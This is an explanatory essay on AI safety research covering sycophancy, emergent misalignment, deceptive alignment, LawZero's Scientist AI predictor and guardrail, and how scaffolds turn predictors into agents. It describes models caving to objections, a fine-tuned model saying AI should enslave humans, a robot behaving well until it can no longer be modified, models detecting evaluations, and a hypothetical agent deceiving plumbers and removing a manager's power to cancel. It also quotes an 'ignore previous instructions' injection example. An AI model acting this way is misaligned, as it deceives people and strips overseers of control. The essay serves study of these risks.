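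Base models defer to claims that appear alongside a question, even before anyone has trained them on approval. A professor's claim sways them more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Base models have learned to produce likely continuations of text, and in ordinary writing "a professor said the answer is B" makes B a more likely continuation, so they could defer without any desire to please the professor. Even a sentence that only mentioned B as one of the options had at least half the effect of the professor's endorsement.

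Giving in to an objection has a different origin. When a model answered correctly, Yao and colleagues replied that they didn't think the answer was right and asked if the model was sure. The three base models that gave usable responses mostly kept their answers. The finished chat models gave up more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

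The models started backing down like this after fine-tuning on example conversations, before any training on people's preferences, so an assistant can evidently learn to back down by copying other assistants that do. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 family but increased it in the OLMo 2 family. Yao and colleagues mainly tested small models that had to answer by choosing a letter, so a larger model that can reason before it replies may behave differently.

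If a model can pick up politeness by imitation, it might pick up more worrying tendencies in the same way. The text used to train base models comes from people who want to survive, gain status and get their own way. To predict the next line of a prisoner's appeal, a network has to represent in some form what the prisoner wants and how people argue for it. Bengio and colleagues think such training plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities.

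A model can predict what a prisoner wants without itself wanting to escape, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without planning to kill anyone. A base model can continue the prisoner's letter in one conversation and the prison governor's reply in the next, and its reward for each word depends only on how well it predicted that word. Imitation would produce a lasting goal only if the model kept acting out much the same character across conversations and that character cared about something outside them. Fine-tuning makes at least the first condition more likely, because developers train the model to always play the same assistant.

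Fine-tuning can also change an assistant in ways its developers did not expect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to requests for help by writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

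A control experiment suggests that the insecure code alone did not cause the hostile answers. Betley and colleagues kept the code the same but changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which made providing it helpful. The hostile answers almost disappeared. One plausible explanation is that the original examples looked like the work of a malicious assistant, so the model learned to write like one on other subjects too.

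Bengio and colleagues include the result in what they call mounting evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour. It shows that a developer can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the new training examples, and that the change persists across conversations. It is weaker evidence that the model has a goal, because the model may only have been imitating a villain. Most of its answers were still harmless, and a system planning to enslave people would have good reason not to tell anyone who asked.

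The difference between imitating a character and having a lasting goal may not matter much to someone who follows the model's advice, since a model that convincingly imitates a malicious doctor can still recommend a lethal dose. It matters more for predicting what happens when people intervene. If the model is imitating a character, changing the prompt or the examples may be enough to replace it, but a model with a lasting goal that includes avoiding modification may behave well until people stop checking. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises the concern that imitation could lead to such a goal, but the experiment with insecure code did not test for one.

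### Networks that learn to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes how a network could acquire an objective that differs from its developers' and isn't copied from anyone else. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Many trained networks resemble the bottle cap. Training searched for numbers that made the network work well, but the network may just apply the rules that training found.

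Sometimes, however, the best network for a task might be one that does its own search for outputs that meet some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its internal objective only has to produce good results in training, so it may differ from the objective that the developers used. In one of their examples, a program learns to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and it would do equally well in training either way. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red.

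Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might favour search. In the model, a limited amount of training effort is divided between developing rules for each kind of problem and developing a general ability to search. Suppose there are 1,000 units of effort, and using half of them to develop search contributes 10 units to every problem. If there are ten kinds of problem, rules alone provide 100 units for each, while half the effort on rules plus the search provides only 50 + 10 = 60. If there are 100 kinds, rules alone provide 10 units for each, while the combination provides 5 + 10 = 15. Search therefore becomes more useful relative to rules as the problems become more varied. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

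Several features of a general-purpose answering system would favour search on this account. People can ask it about almost anything, and many of their questions are new. It also has to predict people, who plan and pursue goals, and it might reuse the machinery for those predictions to do its own planning. Being able to store intermediate results also favours search, and a model can do this by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering, even if it forgets everything afterwards.

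A system can search for the best answer without having a goal about the world. Karnofsky's tool searches for the best road-safety plan but has no goal about whether the town adopts it. It would be worrying if a network instead searched for answers that would make people adopt its plan or give it more computers.

Training might not remove such an objective if the network learned to hide it. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. In their example, developers want a robot to go to corner A of a grid, but its internal objective is to reach corner B. The robot does five runs, and the developers can modify it only after the first and second. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the other three. The robot therefore reaches B most often by behaving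 as its developers want until they can no longer modify it.

An answering system could do the same by giving honest answers during training and manipulative ones later. According to Hubinger and colleagues, three things would have to be true:

- The system has an objective that extends beyond the changes training makes to it.
- It understands that training is selecting it for a particular kind of behaviour, and has some idea of what that behaviour is.
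- It expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because it can do something to stop it.

A capable model could meet the second and third conditions just by learning how people train AI. The first is much harder to explain in a system that developers train on separate questions. Without the first condition, the system would have no reason to hide its objective. Any bad answers the objective caused would show up during training, which would tend to correct them. Hubinger and colleagues think an objective that spans many rounds of training is most plausible when the training setup encourages one, for example because actions in one round affect the next.

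This supports the sceptics' best argument about fitted predictors, which is that training on old records never rewards a network for influencing anything. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same fact in LawZero's proposal for a predictor without goals. But the absence of such a reward does not rule out a network acquiring a preference about the future as a side effect of learning something else. The program in the maze might choose red things over doors even though it never earned more for doing so.

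### Looking for goals in present systems

Asking a system whether it has a goal produces poor evidence. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), an early analysis of systems that act only through text, points out that nobody would know whether to trust the reply. The system may say something hostile because it is imitating text it was trained on, or something reassuring because raters preferred such answers. Researchers have therefore begun to study what models do when they have a choice and what happens inside them.

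*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions with those that would best achieve a candidate goal. The agent performed consistently when the researchers transformed its environment without making the task harder, and when the task included instrumental goals. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The researchers also used simple programs called *probes* to look for information about the goal in the network's internal activity.

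Both methods can give misleading results. The researchers warn that an agent may pursue a goal and still fail to reach it because it lacks the ability. A successful probe would not prove that a network has a goal, since the network also needs information about a goal to follow an instruction or to predict what somebody else will do. An answering system is hardest to test for a goal that nobody gave it, because researchers would have to guess the goal before they could compare the system's behaviour with it.

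Other experiments let the model choose its own goals. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People gradually explored and learned to achieve a range of goals, while most of the models either kept reusing one solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly. People also differed from one another in how they explored and learned, whereas copies of the same model behaved very similarly.

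If copies shared a harmful bias in the same way, asking a second copy for advice would be a poor safeguard. But repeatedly exploiting one solution looks more like a rigid habit than the flexible pursuit of a larger aim. The experiment also told the models to choose goals, so it provides little evidence about whether they would pursue any goal when somebody just asked them a question.

Present chat systems therefore have consistent tendencies that their developers did not choose, and some of these tendencies change what users believe and do. None of the experiments on flattery, insecure code or goal selection shows a system choosing answers to advance a lasting goal about the world, but most of them measured single answers or short conversations, which gave the systems little opportunity to show such a goal. Models with tools have behaved more alarmingly, but they also had tasks to complete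 and ways to act.

Some of these problems could get worse with superhuman systems. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may reward agreement with a mistaken user partly because they share the mistake. A superhuman system would be right about many things its raters had wrong, so training on their approval could penalise correct answers more often. Its wider knowledge would also help it work out how its developers train and test it. Bengio and colleagues report that models can already detect some evaluations and adjust their behaviour, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

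Greater ability does not by itself turn a habit into a goal. A superhuman predictor might model every human motive in detail and still have no goals of its own, while a less capable system might acquire one if developers rewarded it for keeping users over several months. To tell a habit from a goal, researchers would need tests in which the system's usual behaviour works against the goal they suspect. If a chatbot that normally flatters its users began to criticise them whenever criticism would win more approval a month later, the change would be much better evidence of a goal than any amount of flattery.

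## The Scientist AI proposal for a predictor without goals

Finding a hidden goal in a finished system is difficult, so LawZero wants to train a system that is unlikely to acquire one. Bengio and colleagues outlined this design, called *Scientist AI*, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in February 2025. Their *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, revised in July 2026, adds a mathematical argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor.

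Bengio said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if developers can build honesty into an AI, they also get safety. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared such an AI to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. "Honesty" here has a narrow meaning that allows for error. A predictor is honest if its answers depend only on its data, its starting assumptions and the theories it can represent, and not on the effects those answers will have.

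The design aims for all five properties that people associate with a passive system. The predictor answers with probabilities, and with reasons on request. LawZero relies on training to make it unlikely that the predictor prefers any outcome. In the introduction on LawZero's website, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions. In the July text they wrote that it "is given no stake", which is more careful because it describes the training rather than the finished network.

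### Keeping claims apart from facts

To keep the predictor from picking up human drives, LawZero would first rewrite the training text, using an automated program to label every record as either a *factual observation* or a *communication act*. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that somebody said something, with the source and date.

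For example, the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data would state that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true, rather than present the false claim as fact. Most text would become communication acts like this one, including greetings, opinions and moral judgments. The predictor would treat a prisoner's appeal for release as something to explain rather than a style to imitate.

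The predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*. This is the probability that a claim has after one starts with an initial probability, called the *prior*, and updates it on the evidence by the rules of probability. Take a new drug with a 20% chance of working. Its manufacturer claims that it works, but in this invented example manufacturers say so about 95% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. The posterior is

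0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

The manufacturer's claim is weak evidence because the company would probably have made it even if the drug didn't work. If an independent laboratory then reports a good result, which happens with 80% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones, the probability that the drug works rises to 76%. A model that had only learned to imitate text might call the drug effective from the start, because most pages about it come from the manufacturer.

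Scientist AI would apply the same reasoning to theories of what causes what, written as computer programs. Its prior would favour short programs. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, a theory 20 bits longer than its rival starts out about a million times less likely and needs correspondingly strong evidence to become equally likely. Nobody could do this calculation exactly for every possible theory, so developers would train a neural network to approximate the answers.

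A second trained model, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that could help answer a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. Suppose people ask whether a bridge will have to close next winter, and the Explainer proposes that the bridge's steel has corroded. If the predictor gives corrosion a probability of 30%, and closure a probability of 80% with corrosion and 10% without it, the answer should be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. Training would penalise a direct answer of 5% for contradicting these estimates. The real system would average over several sets of proposed statements, and people could read the statements.

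When the data show that an author wrote X, the Explainer must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations. This trains the predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even in subjects like politics, where most of the evidence is what people have said.

Much of the proposal is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what the labelling program must do but do not supply a finished algorithm. They would train the predictor from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. They argue that the rewritten text would preserve everything needed to predict the next word, but they haven't tested whether a predictor trained on it would be as capable.

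### Training that ignores consequences

*Consequence-invariant training* never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects its answers have after release. This rules out training on users' approval and keeping whichever predictor has performed better in live use.

The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers may record what happened after it answered and add this to the data for a later training run, but they can't use those results to decide which version of the current predictor to keep.

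Bengio and colleagues give a formal test for whether training is neutral in this way. Roughly, they swap possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, without changing the past, and ask whether training would treat the swapped predictors the same way. In one of their examples, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. People publish the predictor's forecast, which influences the move. If the predictor gives a step to the right any probability between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true probability.

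A predictor that had the goal of moving the marker to +10 could forecast a 75% chance of a step to the right whenever the marker was below 10, and 25% whenever it was above. Every forecast would be correct, so checking accuracy would not reveal the goal, but the formal test does. Swapping left and right turns +3 into −3, so a neutral predictor that gives a right step 75% at −3 must give it 25% at +3. The predictor with the goal gives it 75% at both positions.

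The example also shows a gap in the test. A predictor that steers the marker towards 0 from both sides gives 75% at −3 and 25% at +3, so it passes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not rule out a goal that looks the same after the swap. They require only the training process to pass, because a network with random starting values would almost certainly fail. A neutral process could therefore still produce a network with a preference. They say the condition is difficult to certify by observing a system's behaviour.

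When publishing a forecast can affect the outcome, the design treats publication as one of the causes of that outcome. In the bank-run example, the predictor would report that either a forecast of 10% or one of 98% would come true if published. A *scaffold*, ordinary program code around the model, then chooses which forecast to release. It must follow written rules that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lower risk of harm. If no forecast would come true, it can choose the one that would come closest.

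This is more useful than the counterfactual oracle, which describes only a world where nobody reads its answer, but it still requires a choice between outcomes. According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), the problem of having several consistent answers moves from the predictor to the scaffold. That is an improvement if people read the scaffold's rules and agree with them, because a preference is much easier to find in code than in a network's parameters.

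### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the predictor to estimate how likely a harmful event is if people get the answer and if they don't. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the risk too much.

The guardrail measures how much releasing an answer would increase the *log-odds* of a disaster, where a probability *p* has log-odds of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If an answer would raise the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold it. If an answer would raise the chance from 30% to 33%, the log-odds rise by only 0.14, and the same guardrail would release it, even though it adds thirty times as many percentage points of risk. Designers who care about the total number of disasters might need a different limit for events that are already likely.

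Small increases can also add up. If 500 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.01, a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 per answer will release them all. Together they could add 5 to the log-odds, raising a risk of 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the system's whole period of use. They don't prove that a guardrail using perfect posterior probabilities would stay within it. Developers would have to check this for each use, perhaps by dividing a total risk allowance among the system's answers.

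The guardrail design relies on the assumption that withholding an answer is safe. That is reasonable when someone asks how to make a virus, but not when a hospital needs a dose within minutes. The guardrail also uses the same kind of predictor that wrote the answer to estimate its harm. If a predictor underestimated the harm from its own advice, the guardrail would let that advice through, so the safety argument has to show that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor.

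### A bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues start by letting the designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event above the overall limit, compared with a system that never answers. They then group predictors by *loss*, a number that measures how far their answers are from the posterior. Predictors in the same *loss band* have nearly the same loss. The argument uses two quantities:

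- *R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's starting values are random.
- *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The central result is

probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ *C_bad* × *R_shell*

In each band, the dangerous share starts at *R_shell* or less, and training multiplies it by at most *C_bad*. The product *R_shell* × *C_bad* is therefore an upper limit on the dangerous share in every band, and on the average across bands. This limit holds at every step of training, which matters because developers might stop before the predictor is accurate.

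Suppose one predictor in a million is dangerous at every loss level. If training makes dangerous predictors at most ten times as common, the probability of getting one is at most 1 in 100,000. If training can make them 100,000 times as common, the limit is 1 in 10. With a factor of a million, the limit is 1, which rules out nothing. The result therefore depends on the assumption that training does not strongly favour dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that nobody can calculate the proportion of dangerous predictors or the factor in practice. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of a dangerous result as "extremely small". Bengio and colleagues claim only that it is small, and their theorem doesn't give a number.

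The Scientist AI proposal's case for a small *R_shell* is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Its example is a predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users. To allow this, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

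Bengio and colleagues present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't need the mistakes to be independent. But the number could be very different if they aren't, because a single flaw can affect thousands of a network's answers. If one predictor in a thousand treated a calm tone as proof of safety, and this was enough to make it approve all 10,000 replies, at least 1 in 1,000 predictors would be dangerous.

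A geometric version of their argument has the same weakness. It represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. Predictors with the same loss have arrows of the same length that point in different directions. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and ten of them matter for some harm. On average, those ten account for 0.1% of the squared length. If the harm requires 10%, their formula implies that no more than about 1 in 10⁷⁹⁶ predictors reach that level. But if predictors share tendencies that limit their errors to 100 independent ways, ten of which matter, then 10% is the average, and about 45% of predictors reach it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that are especially common among predictors with the same loss.

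*R_shell* is also hard to measure among accurate networks, where it matters most. Networks with random starting values almost never forecast well, so researchers can't generate a large sample of accurate ones this way and count how many are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that physicists use to study rare states.

They offer a simpler argument to readers who doubt the assumption about training. With enough computing power, the predictor's answers should approach the posterior, and the guarded system should become as safe as one that uses the posterior. This argument requires no limit on *C_bad*, but it assumes that the training succeeds and that the ideal guardrail is good enough. It provides no assurance about a predictor that is still far from the posterior.

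### Hidden search and unreported knowledge

A network might develop an internal search with its own objective, even if nobody rewarded that objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that, wherever the objective came from, the network would have to underestimate the danger on many connected questions to cause serious harm, and that few predictors with a given loss do so.

That reply supports a small *R_shell*, but the objection is mainly about *C_bad*. A participant in the online discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor of the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules. Training might then favour consequentialists for their accuracy alone.

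A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one in 100,000 random networks at some loss level has a powerful general search, and a tenth of those are dangerous. Then one in a million random networks at that level is dangerous. Now suppose the search helps so much with prediction that half of the trained networks at the same level have it. If a tenth of those are still dangerous, the dangerous share is 5%, which is 50,000 times higher, even though training never rewarded a harmful outcome.

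Another participant replies that developers normally just fit a predictor to past observations, but this does not determine what sort of network fits them best. A network could also search for good explanations without preferring any outcome in the world, in which case far fewer than a tenth of searching networks would be dangerous. The Explainer may help because it does some of the searching in statements that people can read.

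Bengio and colleagues propose comparing predictors with similar losses to check whether anything that guides training, such as the direction of parameter updates, also predicts dangerous behaviour. If something does, *C_bad* may be large.

A low loss by itself offers little reassurance, because it is an average over many questions. The design requires training to give questions about harm a minimum weight. Suppose that weight is 1%, and a predictor is badly wrong on one in 100,000 of these questions. Its mistakes then affect one ten-millionth of the total weight, which would be easy to miss, but they could still be enough for a disaster if they all concerned the same laboratory.

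The predictor might also know about a danger and not report it. AI safety researchers call the general problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. Wiblin explains that a current language model may represent the truth internally but answer as some character would. Scientist AI is meant to let people ask directly whether something is true. Its Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language, and those reasons affect the answer, so a made-up justification should lead to contradictions that training penalises. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could hold knowledge that never appears in the Explainer's statements. For that case, they rely on the argument that few such networks would make the coordinated mistakes that serious harm requires.

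It is also uncertain whether "X is true" would come to mean that X is true, and not just that it sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports a relevant test on ordinary language models. The researchers showed a model examples of obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then tested it on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds plausible would do badly. As training went on, the models switched back and forth between tracking truth and tracking plausibility instead of steadily improving.

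The result shows that more training on more text may not teach a network the difference, although it doesn't test Scientist AI, because those models learned from ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues expect the difference to emerge because a single fact can explain many separate records. A bridge collapse, for example, would explain the newspaper reports, the diverted buses and the engineers' measurements. They call this an assumption that developers should test, for instance by asking about the same claim in different words and languages, or by comparing "X is true" with "somebody said X".

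### Limited data and learning without acting

The posterior can be no better than the evidence behind it. If the data contain no evidence that a new chemical is toxic, the posterior probability that it is toxic will be low, and the guardrail will let through instructions for using it. This would not violate the bound, because the bound is defined using the same posterior probability of danger. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorems don't settle.

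The Scientist AI researchers address the gap between the network's answers and the posterior by arguing that limited computing power makes a predictor less accurate but doesn't give it a reason to steer events. The system can also leave a margin for error, or withhold an answer when it is uncertain. The researchers prove that confident mistakes, such as giving a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, become rare as training continues, provided that the network's answers approach the posterior on the questions people typically ask. The proof doesn't cover every individual question, and a confident mistake may do the most damage on an unusual one, such as a question about a new weapon.

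The accuracy argument also assumes that at least one of the theories the system can represent is correct. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft essay on the LessWrong forum, examines this assumption in an earlier proof (Bengio and others, 2025) about using a Bayesian system to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or code, which should be enough to express any known scientific theory. But being able to express the right theory doesn't help much if there is too little data to identify it or the network is too small to use it.

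The draft essay also mentions critics who argue that a system can't learn causes without acting. For example, comparing people who take a medicine with people who don't may not show whether it works, because sick people are more likely to take it. A scientist can avoid this problem by giving the medicine to a randomly chosen half of the patients. But Scientist AI wouldn't have to run that trial itself, because its data would include the results of trials that people ran. It could also use simple facts about causation, such as that causes come before their effects.

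The criticism is stronger for questions nobody has investigated yet. An AI agent could design an experiment, run it and use the result to choose the next one. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold or human scientists gather new evidence, as long as the predictor's training never rewards it for the effects of its suggestions. Their approach might be slower than using an agent, and a company racing its competitors might not accept the delay.

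### What the argument leaves out

The bound covers only the danger that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude several other ways in which the system could do harm:

- A person could deliberately use an honest prediction to hurt others.
- The predictor could make an honest mistake because it has too little data or computing power.
- Attackers could design questions to mislead the predictor, or corrupt the data and starting assumptions before training.
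- Developers could build an agent on top of the predictor.
- Several predictors could interact in ways that make the whole system unsafe, even if each one is safe by itself.

The labels on the training data may provide some protection against attackers. If a web page contained the words "ignore previous instructions", the predictor would receive them as a record that somebody wrote them, not as an order. The labels wouldn't stop an attacker who had taken control of the labelling program. The designers also have to choose which harmful event to guard against, and the theorem doesn't show whether they have chosen well.

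*AI Safety* (2026) recommends Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent checks and controls on how people use the system. This layered approach makes sense because the proof does not show that the predictor is safe in every use.

Scientist AI is still under development. In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and searches found no later test or independent critique of their bound.

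The Scientist AI proposal includes a way to test the claim that *R_shell* is small. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting values, sort them by loss and try to make each one approve harmful actions. If many predictors with similar losses approved them, the claim would be wrong. If none did, the claim could still be wrong, because the tests might have missed the questions on which the predictors were dangerous.

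## How an answering system becomes part of an agent

The bound on dangerous predictors does not cover agents that developers build on top of a predictor, and building such an agent takes very little code. A program around the model, called a scaffold, sends it questions and carries out the answers. The combination can therefore act in the world, even though the model still only answers questions in text.

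### From answers to actions

Suppose a small museum's boiler has broken down, and the museum wants it repaired by Friday for under £300. Someone gives a scaffold this task, an email account and a payment card. It then works as follows:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task, a list of permitted actions and a record of everything that has happened so far. It asks, "What should be done next?"
2. The model answers, "Email these three plumbers and ask for quotes."
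3. The scaffold sends the emails.
4. When the replies arrive, the scaffold adds them to the record and asks the same question again.
5. The model recommends a plumber who can come on Thursday for £260. The scaffold books the visit, and keeps asking until the model replies that the task is finished.

An adviser could have given the museum's manager the same answers one at a time. But the loop offsets three of the five properties that people associate with a passive system. The model still outputs only text, but the loop uses that text to send emails and spend money. The model responds only when prompted, but a program prompts it every few seconds. It may forget each question after answering, but the record supplies everything it needs to know. The loop doesn't change the other two properties, having no preference about outcomes and having had training that ignored consequences, because they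 belong to the model itself.

A scaffold can even make an agent out of a predictor that never recommends anything. The scaffold goes through a list of actions, asks the predictor how likely each one is to get the boiler repaired in time, and carries out the one with the highest probability. Suppose the predictor gives 40% for waiting for the museum's usual plumber, 70% for emailing three others, and 85% for falsely telling those three that an elderly resident has no heating. The scaffold then sends the false message. The combined system has deceived the plumbers to get the boiler repaired, even though every forecast was honest and the predictor did not have that goal.

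Tallinn made this point in his May 2011 emails with Karnofsky. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Such a program could also ask for improvements to the oracle's code and install them. Tallinn therefore thought a safe oracle would be inherently unstable, since somebody could connect a master program to it deliberately or through a bug.

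Karnofsky agreed that turning an oracle into an agent would probably be easy. He was more worried about people using an oracle to seize power, and he thought they would keep it as an oracle. They would ask it to design weapons and show them the plan, and they would be very unwilling to let it act on its own. That may be true of would-be dictators, but it is less relevant to a museum that wants its boiler repaired. Karnofsky also wrote that connecting Google Maps to one's car was neither easy nor tempting, though commercial driverless taxis now do roughly that.

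### Relabelling a classifier as a player

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper on Scientist AI, contrasts a chess-playing AI, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no such preference. A commenter objected that one could easily train a classifier to rate chess moves by quality, and that labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would then be all it took to make it an agent.

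For example, a classifier trained on old chess games might estimate that White wins 62% of the time after a certain knight move, 55% after a pawn move and 31% after a queen move. A website could print these estimates as commentary. If a program instead plays the highest-rated move each turn, the same classifier makes up most of a chess-playing system.

The objection shows that people can't judge how dangerous a system is by looking at the network alone. It doesn't show that the classifier was an agent all along. Another participant in the discussion argued that what is worrying about an agent is that it selects its outputs to cause an outcome, even if people try to prevent that outcome. Its outputs therefore depend on what people will do with them. An oracle's outputs depend on some other criterion, such as truth. (The participant set aside self-fulfilling forecasts.)

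To apply this test to the chess program, suppose its owner edits one line so that the program plays the lowest-rated move. The classifier gives the same ratings as before, and the program loses nearly every game. A classifier that wanted to win and knew about the edit would reverse its ratings.

Participants on both sides accepted that some kinds of training make a system more agentic than others do. The extremes range from rewarding a system for a company's share price after years of rapid decisions to scoring each output directly and ignoring its effects. Participants disagreed about whether this difference would still matter in a superhuman system. One suggested that a less agentic method might need much more computing power to reach a given ability, such as finding a cure for cancer, and that the extra computing power might itself produce more agency. The method could therefore result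 in either more or less agency overall, and the participant thought it might take experiments to find out which.

### Where the goal lies

In the museum example, the manager wants a working boiler, the scaffold contains a rule for choosing actions, and the predictor may have no goal. When somebody tries to stop the system, it matters which of the three has the goal.

Suppose the manager might cancel the repair to save money. The scaffold's list of actions includes changing who may cancel bookings, and the predictor honestly reports that removing the manager's permission would raise the chance of a repair from 85% to 97%. The scaffold removes the permission. Omohundro expected the same behaviour from a chess robot trying to avoid being switched off, but here the knowledge comes from the predictor and the goal from a line of code. The argument for conflict can therefore apply to the whole system,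 even though the model alone does not satisfy the argument's first premise, that the system has goals about the world.

Some safety remains in this arrangement. The goal is written in code that people can read and change, and the predictor will not interfere. The scaffold can also query the predictor before taking each action, with questions such as "Will this deceive anyone?" or "Will this make it harder for the manager to cancel?" An honest predictor would answer yes when that is true, and the scaffold could then reject the action, but only if somebody had thought to include the question.

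Much of this safety is lost if the scaffold prompts an ordinary language model for the next action. The model's output then determines which actions are considered, so any habit or goal it picked up in training can influence the choice. People can still edit the scaffold, but that would not remove a goal from the model, and the model's answers about its own suggestions may not be honest.

The loop also makes serious harm from a rare mistake more likely. If each answer has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm and the mistakes are independent, a scaffold that carries out 200 answers has about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

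### Bengio's plan for honest agents

Bengio used to present Scientist AI mainly as an alternative to agents. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours that he also wants to build agents from it, because the world is demanding them. The predictor's first use would still be as a guardrail for other companies' agents, which Bengio and colleagues also propose.

The next step would be an agent much like the museum's scaffold, except that it would score each action by how likely it is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the safety goal is that nobody is deceived, the false story about the elderly resident scores close to zero, and the agent sends the honest emails instead.

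Wiblin, the interviewer, recalled that people used to criticise the plan because an oracle would be too easy to turn into an agent. Bengio replied that the important thing is to stop the agent from exploiting the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, it will almost always stop an agent that occasionally proposes a harmful action by accident. But if an agent has learned to predict the guardrail's decisions and searches through a million harmful actions, it will find about 100 that the guardrail approves. Bengio calls the fully adversarial case hopeless, because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

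He would therefore use one network both to choose actions and to judge them. Developers would train the two abilities together, so that training never pushes the agent towards actions that the guardrail judges unreliably. As with the predictor's answers, the system could also reject an action when the network was too uncertain about it.

This should prevent a clever agent from outwitting a weaker guardrail. It would not help with a danger that the network fails to recognise in either role. Bengio expects to prove that such an agent would have an exponentially small chance of achieving any harmful goal that is too difficult for an untrained network. However, the published bound applies only to the predictor, and a separate argument is needed for an agent that chooses actions for their outcomes.

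Bengio also said that the agent would need about as much computing power as the leading models, which his nonprofit could not provide alone. The guarantee would not stop someone from removing the guardrail or telling the agent to look after itself.

### Whether agents are inevitable

Critics of answering systems argue that nobody knows how to build a safe one, and that people will build agents even if somebody does. These claims are easy to confuse, but Steve Byrnes separates them in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He traces the first, a technical claim, to Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky, and the second, about competition, to a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern.

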